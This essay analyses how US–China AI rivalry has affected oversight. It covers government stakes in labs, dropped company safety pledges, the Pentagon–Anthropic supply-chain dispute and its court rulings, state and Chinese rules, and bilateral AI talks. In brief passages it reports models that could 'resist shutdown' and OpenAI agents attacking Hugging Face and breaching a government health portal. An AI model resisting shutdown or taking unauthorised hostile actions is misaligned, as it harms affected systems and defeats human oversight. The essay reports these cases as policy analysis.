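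A government that holds a minority stake in a company it regulates has a conflict of interest. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5 per cent of their shares, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. OpenAI was later seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which 5 per cent would be worth $70 billion. If a regulator delayed a model and the company lost a tenth of its value, the government would lose $7 billion. It would lose far more from a catastrophe, but the cost of the delay would be immediate and certain. Placing the shares in a fund with no say over the regulator would reduce this problem.

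A "golden share" gives the state a veto over particular decisions. The US government took one in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. It can now block moves such as closing certain plants. A similar share in an AI laboratory could let the government stop a dangerous release, or force the company to drop a restriction on military use. The effect on oversight would depend on who held the veto and whether they had to explain their decisions publicly.

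A president can also have great influence over a company without any shares in it. Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and got it back 11 days later, after Trump intervened, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. No statute or contract gave the president a role in that decision.

Full nationalisation would be much harder in the United States. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, and paying $1.4 trillion for OpenAI alone would take about a fifth of annual federal spending. In China the party can direct a company without buying it, so formal nationalisation would add less to the state's control than it would in the United States.

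Nationalisation could make development safer. If the government merged the American laboratories, they would no longer race each other, and a race with fewer teams is less dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A state laboratory would also answer to an inspector general and depend on Congress for money.

But other checks would disappear. States could no longer apply their AI laws to the project directly, people it harmed could sue only where Congress allowed, and secrecy rules could make it a crime for employees to warn the public. Investors would also lose their right to information. Anthropic warns in the draft prospectus for its share offering that its models could "resist shutdown", according to Common Dreams, and a secret government project would not have to publish such a warning. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who have studied the idea of a single Western AGI project,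 think it would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate so much power.

A president who builds up control of a laboratory through contracts, licences and small ownership stakes may never need Congress to pass a law nationalising it. Congress would then lose the chance to use that law to require inspections and reporting and to set limits on use.

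## What has happened to oversight in the two countries

Warnings that a race would weaken safeguards can now be checked against several years of laws, court rulings and company decisions. As with the Cold War, the loss of a safeguard counts as an effect of the race only if the safeguard would probably have survived without a rival. It also matters whether anyone later restored it.

Both countries began by tightening oversight of AI. China's first rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023. That October, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report safety tests of their most powerful models. Both governments added these rules even though their rivalry was well under way, as the United States had restricted chip sales to China in October 2022.

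### Washington drops its own rules

Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order, in which he made "global AI dominance" national policy and told officials to undo any action taken under Biden's order that hindered it.

Competition was therefore a stated reason, although the new order does not name China. But party politics would have been enough to get Biden's order cancelled. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to cancel it because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", while Biden had kept it despite facing the same competition from China. The cancellation also removed less oversight than it seems to have done, because the Commerce Department never finished the rule for regular reporting that it proposed in September 2024.

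The US government kept some of its ability to test models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests for dangerous skills such as hacking, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found easier to hijack than American ones. Rivalry with China probably helped the office survive by giving it work that the new administration valued.

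A more ambitious attempt to loosen the rules failed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Abiri recounts that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The count exaggerates the opposition, because the sponsors gave up after a compromise collapsed. But Republican governors and senators had helped defeat the moratorium. Some of them wanted to protect state laws they liked, such as a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, and the argument about China did not persuade them to give those laws up.

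Supporters failed again that autumn when they tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order, writing that the country was in a race with adversaries and that its companies could win only without cumbersome regulation. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws he considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so these laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. AI companies would want a single national rulebook even if China had no AI industry, because complying with a different set of rules in each state costs more.

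### Two companies withdraw their pledges

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It withdrew the promise on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

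Google also had American competitors. During 2024 OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses, Meta had opened its models to the American armed forces, and Anthropic had begun to supply intelligence agencies through the defence contractor Palantir. Google could easily lose a Pentagon contract to OpenAI, but not to a Chinese company such as Alibaba. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI, and Google's Gemini was the first model on it.

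Anthropic's change shows the effect of competition more clearly. Since 2023 its safety policy had included a promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped the promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who knows its rivals' capabilities takes only as much care as its lead allows, and Anthropic's new policy came close to making that a rule. However, its nearest competitors were OpenAI and Google, so competition among American companies alone could have led to the same decision.

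Both companies could withdraw their promises without approval from a legislature or a court. Any safeguard that depends on a company's own policy has this weakness, whether the pressure to drop it comes from Beijing or from a competitor in San Francisco.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to lift two limits on the military's use of its models. The refusal started a legal fight over whether a supplier may restrict how the government uses AI.

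American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users could use Claude for some purposes forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

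In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

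Both limits went further than American law does. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. Federal agencies have bought location records from data brokers, though they would need a warrant to demand the same records from a phone company. AI could combine such records into a profile of almost anyone. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that work without human involvement, according to WFMD. If he was right, the dispute was mostly about who would decide whether such uses were allowed.

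It came to a head within two months:

- On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.
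- On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, under two different laws.
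- On 9 March Anthropic sued in California and in Washington.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the night of the deadline. It accepted the "all lawful" wording but said the deal respected similar limits.

Rivalry with China was in the background of the dispute. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the armed forces to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. But Trump did not mention China in his post, where he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that wanted to dictate how the military fights. A government that cared mainly about the race would also have had a strong reason to keep a model it admired. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. Dislike of a supplier's conditions and anger at a critic would have been enough to cause the dispute, even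 without a foreign competitor.

### Two courts and two laws

On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the broader ban. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of the military's AI supply during a war (quoted in Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

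Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August and permanently blocked the designation. Anthropic won four of its five claims, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains. Lin found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after officials had taken two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery. The government later conceded that Anthropic could not, and was left arguing that it did not trust the company.

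On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because the laws differ, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile.

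Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. The majority said its decision depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Officials had skipped steps the law requires before applying such a label, but the majority considered the error harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

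The Pentagon has a serious case. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, stresses the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. A commander should not find out during an operation that the software blocks a lawful use. Voters can also remove a president, but not the head of an AI company.

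However, as Lin pointed out, the Pentagon could have solved that problem by changing suppliers. The designation also stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, since every major American developer trains its models to refuse some requests. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's argument that any American firm could now face punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand.

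On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that supporters of a rehearing said the company's position strengthens America's edge in AI, so both sides now claim their position helps the country compete. The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. News reports up to 3 December mentioned no decision.

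The broad ban is therefore void for now, while the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work is in force. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the migration was nearly complete. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, which goes well beyond the two limits the California court described.

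Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars, but on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A small contractor with one big customer would find it much harder to hold out against the Pentagon.

### New rules in the states and an accord in Washington

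Several US states tightened their AI rules while the federal government loosened its own. Two California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. One requires developers of frontier models to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and forbids them to punish whistleblowers. The other covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and requires their operators to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.

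New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November 2026. Illinois chose audits, which can reveal whether a company is keeping the promises in its published plan.

These laws count against the claim that a race makes regulation impossible, since California is home to most of the leading American AI companies. But the laws are mild. California's frontier law sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company like OpenAI. New York's legislature had voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul got that ban removed in negotiations before she signed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder successor a year later.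 Lobbyists had warned him about China, but his veto message objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. Ordinary lobbying and the wish to keep an important industry in the state could explain the outcomes in both states.

Federal officials also became more active in 2026. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In an inquiry the FTC can force companies to hand over documents, but the inquiry does not by itself place any new duty on them.

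The day before, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It does not cover other companies or limit what government agencies do with AI. It may still have some indirect legal force, because the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that falsely tells customers it is following the accord.

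The accord partly reverses the loosening of January 2025, since the administration again wants someone to check the leading developers. But Biden's order legally required companies to report to the government, while the accord relies on their word. Trump's public position has not changed much. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but in the same speech opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran (2026) reports.

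### What China regulates

China has tightened its rules almost continuously. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video with both a visible notice and data hidden in the file. Platforms must look for the hidden data and warn users when they find it. Officials justified the labeling rules as a way to fight fraud and misinformation, problems that China would have even without competition from the United States.

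China's rules for AI services that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human if a user threatened suicide. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom humanlike agents ahead of the rules, so Beijing was willing to make its own companies withdraw products during the supposed race. China and California adopted rules for this kind of chatbot within about a year of each other, so the rules give neither country much of an advantage.

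China's cabinet listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. The legislature instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, which took effect in January 2026, supports research and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. Setting the general law aside is probably the closest Chinese counterpart to American deregulation, though Beijing did not publicly attribute the decision to the United States. Fear of slowing Chinese companies down is a plausible reason, but regulators may simply prefer narrow rules that they can change in months.

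Much of what China requires of AI developers is censorship. Their models must uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard sets out how to test this. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate list of questions it should not answer. The model must also answer at least 95 per cent of a list of acceptable questions, so that it cannot pass by refusing everything. These tests do not measure whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. An official framework from September 2025 does discuss such dangers, including loss of control over AI, but it is guidance rather than law.

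Censorship makes building a chatbot slower and more expensive, but the Communist Party has kept it despite competition, just as rich countries have kept costly restrictions on nuclear power.

### Regulating companies and checking the state

China regulates AI companies more than the United States does, but that doesn't mean it has more oversight of AI. Oversight also has to reach the people who use AI, and the most powerful user in either country is the government. A rule that makes companies obey officials doesn't add a check on those officials unless a court, a legislature or a journalist can use it against them.

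China's rules on facial recognition constrain companies more than the police. Since June 2025, companies have had to offer people another way to identify themselves, and may not put the cameras in places such as hotel rooms and public toilets. The rules still allow cameras in public places for public security, and the police decide what that requires. China's rules for generative AI similarly cover services offered to the public, but not systems that a ministry builds for its own use. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company in Anthropic's position would have had little hope of winning a case against the defence ministry.

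American companies face fewer rules than Chinese ones, while the American government faces more checks than China's. Some of those checks have weakened since 2025. In his first weeks back in office, Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies, including the Pentagon's. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, leaving it with too few members to act. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that independently tests new weapons by about half, saying this would remove duplication and save money.

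Competition with China was not the stated reason for any of these decisions, and a president who dislikes independent officials could dismiss them without it. The decisions still matter for an AI race because the Pentagon told Anthropic, in effect, that the law already protects Americans, and the dismissed officials were among the people whose job was to notice if it did not.

### Whether a rival changes public opinion

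In a democracy, rivalry might also weaken safeguards by changing what voters want. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 per cent opposed fully autonomous weapons and 26 per cent supported them. Horowitz suspected that the answers depended on context. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he varied what Americans read about the weapons' military usefulness and about who else was developing them. Support rose significantly when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons.

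For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Dafoe showed 2,000 Americans short texts about the AI race with China. A nationalist text about staying ahead had little effect. A text about the risk of an arms race leading to war made people less willing to invest in military AI to keep up.

Americans also seem to prefer safety rules to faster AI development. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that urges the United States to out-compete China, so the result does not reflect the sponsor's interest. The survey was not an experiment, so it cannot show how people would respond to news of a Chinese breakthrough.

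A rival's progress may make people more willing to accept autonomous weapons than to give up safety rules. The argument for matching a rival's autonomous weapons is shorter and more convincing than the argument that a rival's progress makes it wise to stop testing one's own chatbots. That would fit the record so far, in which Congress refused to override the states while the Pentagon pressed for fewer limits on military use. But the experiments measure what Americans think minutes after reading a paragraph, and the Pentagon changed its contracts without consulting voters.

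### Building values into the technology

Competition can also give a society a reason to promote its values. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) argues that designers build values into technology, deliberately or not, and that people elsewhere absorb those values when they adopt it. Drexel gives the example of Roman engineers, who sent water first to public fountains, then to public baths, and only later to private homes. On this view, the United States and China compete partly over whose assumptions about privacy, authority and free speech spread with their models, and a country that wants to win has to decide what its AI is for.

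Drexel thinks that China understands this and that the United States mostly does not. Beijing requires by law that systems reflect its values, and it supports companies that export systems shaped by those values, such as "smart city" surveillance. He says American statements of principle are often "only window dressing". American companies have also helped build China's surveillance industry. He doubts that a technical lead would spread American values by itself. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a tool of censorship.

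His argument resembles Dudziak's account of the Cold War, when foreign criticism gave American officials a reason to oppose segregation. So far there is little sign of a similar effect with AI. China's censorship began long before the AI race. The clearest American attempt to put values into models is Trump's July 2025 order telling agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. He issued it in response to what he called "woke AI" rather than to China.

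Drexel proposes a presidential council or a congressional commission on democratic AI, modelled on George W. Bush's council on bioethics. It would have to decide which values count as American. Anthropic and the Pentagon both claimed to be defending those values. A ban on mass surveillance of citizens is an obvious way to distinguish American AI from China's, but Congress would have to pass it into law for it to bind the Pentagon regardless of which company supplied the model.

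## Whether agreement, strong defences or one side's victory would relieve the pressure

If Congress banned the Pentagon from mass surveillance, members who wanted to repeal the ban could point out that the Chinese army had no such limit. How long a country keeps a safeguard that puts it at a disadvantage therefore depends partly on whether anything eases the rivalry. Assadi names three conditions that could in principle ease it. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. States could agree to avoid those practices, and keep the agreement without a government above them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a state could fall behind its rivals without risking conquest.

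If the United States or China won the race so completely that it could disarm everyone else, it would in effect be a world government. A smaller victory would keep it safe only until its rivals caught up.

### The odds of an unchosen future

Assadi uses the three conditions to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, one that competition brings about and almost no one would have chosen:

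P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts these probabilities at 90, 70 and 50 per cent. That person should consider an evolutionary future at least 31.5 per cent likely (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315). The figure is a minimum because each condition only makes choice possible. A world government could still let competition continue, or it could break up after a century. The figure also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. With a 10 per cent chance that it does not, the minimum falls to about 28 per cent.

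Assadi wants to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the danger, and he does not argue for any particular numbers. If all three factors are equal, each has to be below about 37 per cent for the product to fall under 5 per cent. The product could also fall that low if a person were nearly certain that a single remedy would work.

The bound depends on the premise that competition is certain to decide the outcome when all three remedies are missing. Assadi finds it hard to see what else could prevent that, but he does not prove the premise. If the probability that competition decides the outcome is one half instead, the bound in the example drops to about 16 per cent.

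At least one case suggests that the chance is below 100 per cent. From 1807 Britain spent some sixty years suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, at a cost that the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape put at nearly 2 per cent of national income a year. Britain had no world government to help it, and several other countries cooperated late and reluctantly. But it had the strongest navy in the world, which gave it something close to a defensive advantage. This partial remedy was enough to sustain a costly value for two generations, and the formula does not account for partial remedies. For the United States and China over the next few decades, a partial remedy that protects one specific value would be worth a lot.

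### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly the same, though the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

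Such a channel can keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it need not slow an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963, following the Cuban missile crisis. The AI channel also needs rules that do not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. He thinks a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. California and New York have laws on reporting incidents, but companies send those reports to the states, not to the federal officials who would have to warn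 Beijing.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more ambitious claim, telling CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. If both armies kept to that, it would protect human control over killing, one of the values most exposed to the rivalry. But VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this commitment. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning weapons.

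Bessent described the agreement differently later in the interview, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An officer who approved a week of air strikes in advance would satisfy that version even if software then chose every target. Volný's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. By 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

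Biden and Xi's understanding of November 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and had no inspections either, but both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. It was an easy promise, because neither leader wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. An agreement relieves competitive pressure only if at least one side gives up something it would otherwise have kept. Speed is an advantage in ordinary combat, so a written version of what Bessent described would be worth considerably more than the 2024 understanding.

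Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on the day of Bessent's interview and said superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls the announcement a new move for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China, but adds that he gave no details or dates.

The mood at the summit was friendlier than the two governments' policies. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened its chip controls three days earlier and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Scholars at Fudan University, citing Reuters, say that trade negotiators now coordinate most of the AI talks. It helps that those teams meet often, but a dispute over tariffs could now delay talks on safety. The new dialogue was due to meet by the end of November, and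 Xinhua's account of the summit mentions no separate session. The Group of 20 summit in Miami in December was to be the two presidents' next chance to put something in writing.

### Why a deal that both sides want can fail

James Fearon gave the standard account of this problem in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Because war is destructive, two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to divide what they both want accordingly, without fighting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a territory is worth 100 to each of two states, that the first would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and that each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the first state and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than a war.

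The two sides may still fail to agree, because each has private information and a reason to exaggerate. Proving a claim can also be dangerous. In Assadi's example, the United States could hardly prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without helping an enemy find them. Similarly, a government could show a rival how capable its best AI model was by letting the rival test it, but the rival could then train its own model on the answers.

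Even with perfect information, neither state can bind itself to a deal. Once the first state has its 60, it is stronger and can demand more. AI makes this commitment problem worse because the balance of power could change within months. Elections also add to the problem. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an essay in that magazine, reports an unspoken consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return once Trump leaves office, if not sooner. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two sides' official summaries and finds that they mean different things by the "strategic stability" they endorsed in May.

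Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as the throne of Spain. People who believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world see AI as that kind of prize. Market share is easy to divide, so an economic race should be easier to settle than a race to build superintelligence first.

States and communities sometimes cooperate without anyone forcing them to. Assadi mentions the campaign against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a fishing community in Alanya, Turkey, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s the fishers there divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves, which was practical because each fisher could see whether someone else was in his spot.

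A Chinese general cannot see whether an American drone waits for human approval, and inspecting the drone would not settle the question because its owner could change the software the next day. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it is to trust software that a rival helped to write. Contestants wrote programs for an imaginary disarmament treaty, under which a computer would check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead and answer only yes or no, so that it revealed no secrets. The programs had to look honest to expert readers but be possible to fool. In the winning entry, a small change in the amount of data analysed let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. A state could have used it to claim credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping its real ones.

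Limits on very large training runs may be easier to check than limits on weapons, because the data centres are big and use a lot of electricity. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips store occasional snapshots of the models they train, which inspectors could compare with the owner's declared records. Each government would have to know who holds advanced chips and give inspectors access to them. Such a treaty could slow the race, but only if officials monitored companies and researchers more closely.

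Deposits could make countries' promises more credible. Jon Hovi and colleagues have suggested that countries signing an environmental treaty pay a deposit and lose it if they cheat. Assadi thinks the idea could extend to peace treaties. A deposit would suit an agreement on, say, testing AI models before release, but no deposit would deter a government that expected cheating to give it a decisive strategic advantage.

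### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to host outside evaluators and coordinate on the speed of progress, and he asked countries to cooperate. Anthropic promised to host evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

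Seven months earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone. The two positions are consistent, because a company that slows down alone loses its place, which need not happen if all the companies slow down together. That is also a reason for suspicion, since a company near the front has something to gain if everyone agrees to slow down. But some of those worried work for companies that want to catch up. VOA reports that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

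Trump has refused, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that in December he still maintained that nobody could hold back AI development. His administration has meanwhile set deadlines for the September accord. The companies are to have their safety teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027.

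If he resisted a slowdown only because he feared China, one that bound both countries should appeal to him. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Shenzhen he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but in the same remarks he ruled out rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That objection would apply even without China, so a deal with Beijing would probably remove only part of his resistance.

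### What nuclear weapons already protect

Assadi's example of a strong defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean. Until ships could cross the ocean reliably, farmers could not reach the most remote islands, and the foragers there went on living as before. Nuclear weapons similarly protect the United States and China, which can keep values that put them at a competitive disadvantage without risking invasion. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

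A state that is confident it can retaliate after an attack can ignore much of its rivals' buildup. For more than fifty years after its first nuclear test in 1964, China kept at most a few hundred warheads, while the two superpowers built tens of thousands each. Chinese leaders thought a small force that could hit back was enough. But the superpowers could also retaliate after any attack, and they raced anyway. China, too, has been expanding its arsenal quickly since about 2020. Many analysts think one reason is that American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons made Beijing doubt that a small force would survive. A government that fears AI could defeat its deterrent will feel the same pressure to build, whether or not the fear is justified.

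Deterrence does little to protect a state's rank. No American president would threaten nuclear war over Brazil buying Chinese AI or China's economy becoming the larger one. Some of this rivalry might fade as both countries get richer. Assadi cites Ben Garfinkel's argument that people value each extra dollar less as they grow wealthier, so fighting over wealth loses its appeal. That argument doesn't apply to rank, because only one country can be first, however rich both are.

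The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, and Britain kept its Parliament and courts. The United States was a much less alarming successor than China appears from Washington, but the example shows that a country can be overtaken without giving up its institutions. A government that drops a safeguard to protect its rank is therefore making a choice, and voters can reasonably ask whether the rank is worth losing the safeguard.

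Cyberattacks are a harder case because they do real damage but are too small for a nuclear threat to deter. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He is partly right, since a company with the best model may find the holes in its own software first. But he was wrong to claim that any AI attack "comes from" Chinese models, as OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Faster American development does not protect Americans from American systems that their makers cannot control, while better-secured hospitals and power stations would help against attacks from either country.

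Defensive advantage also has drawbacks. It protects dictators as well as democracies, as the Kim family's long rule in North Korea suggests. And nuclear deterrence works only by keeping cities at risk. If the chance of a nuclear war were 0.5 per cent a year (an invented figure), the chance over fifty years would be about 22 per cent.

### What a winner would do

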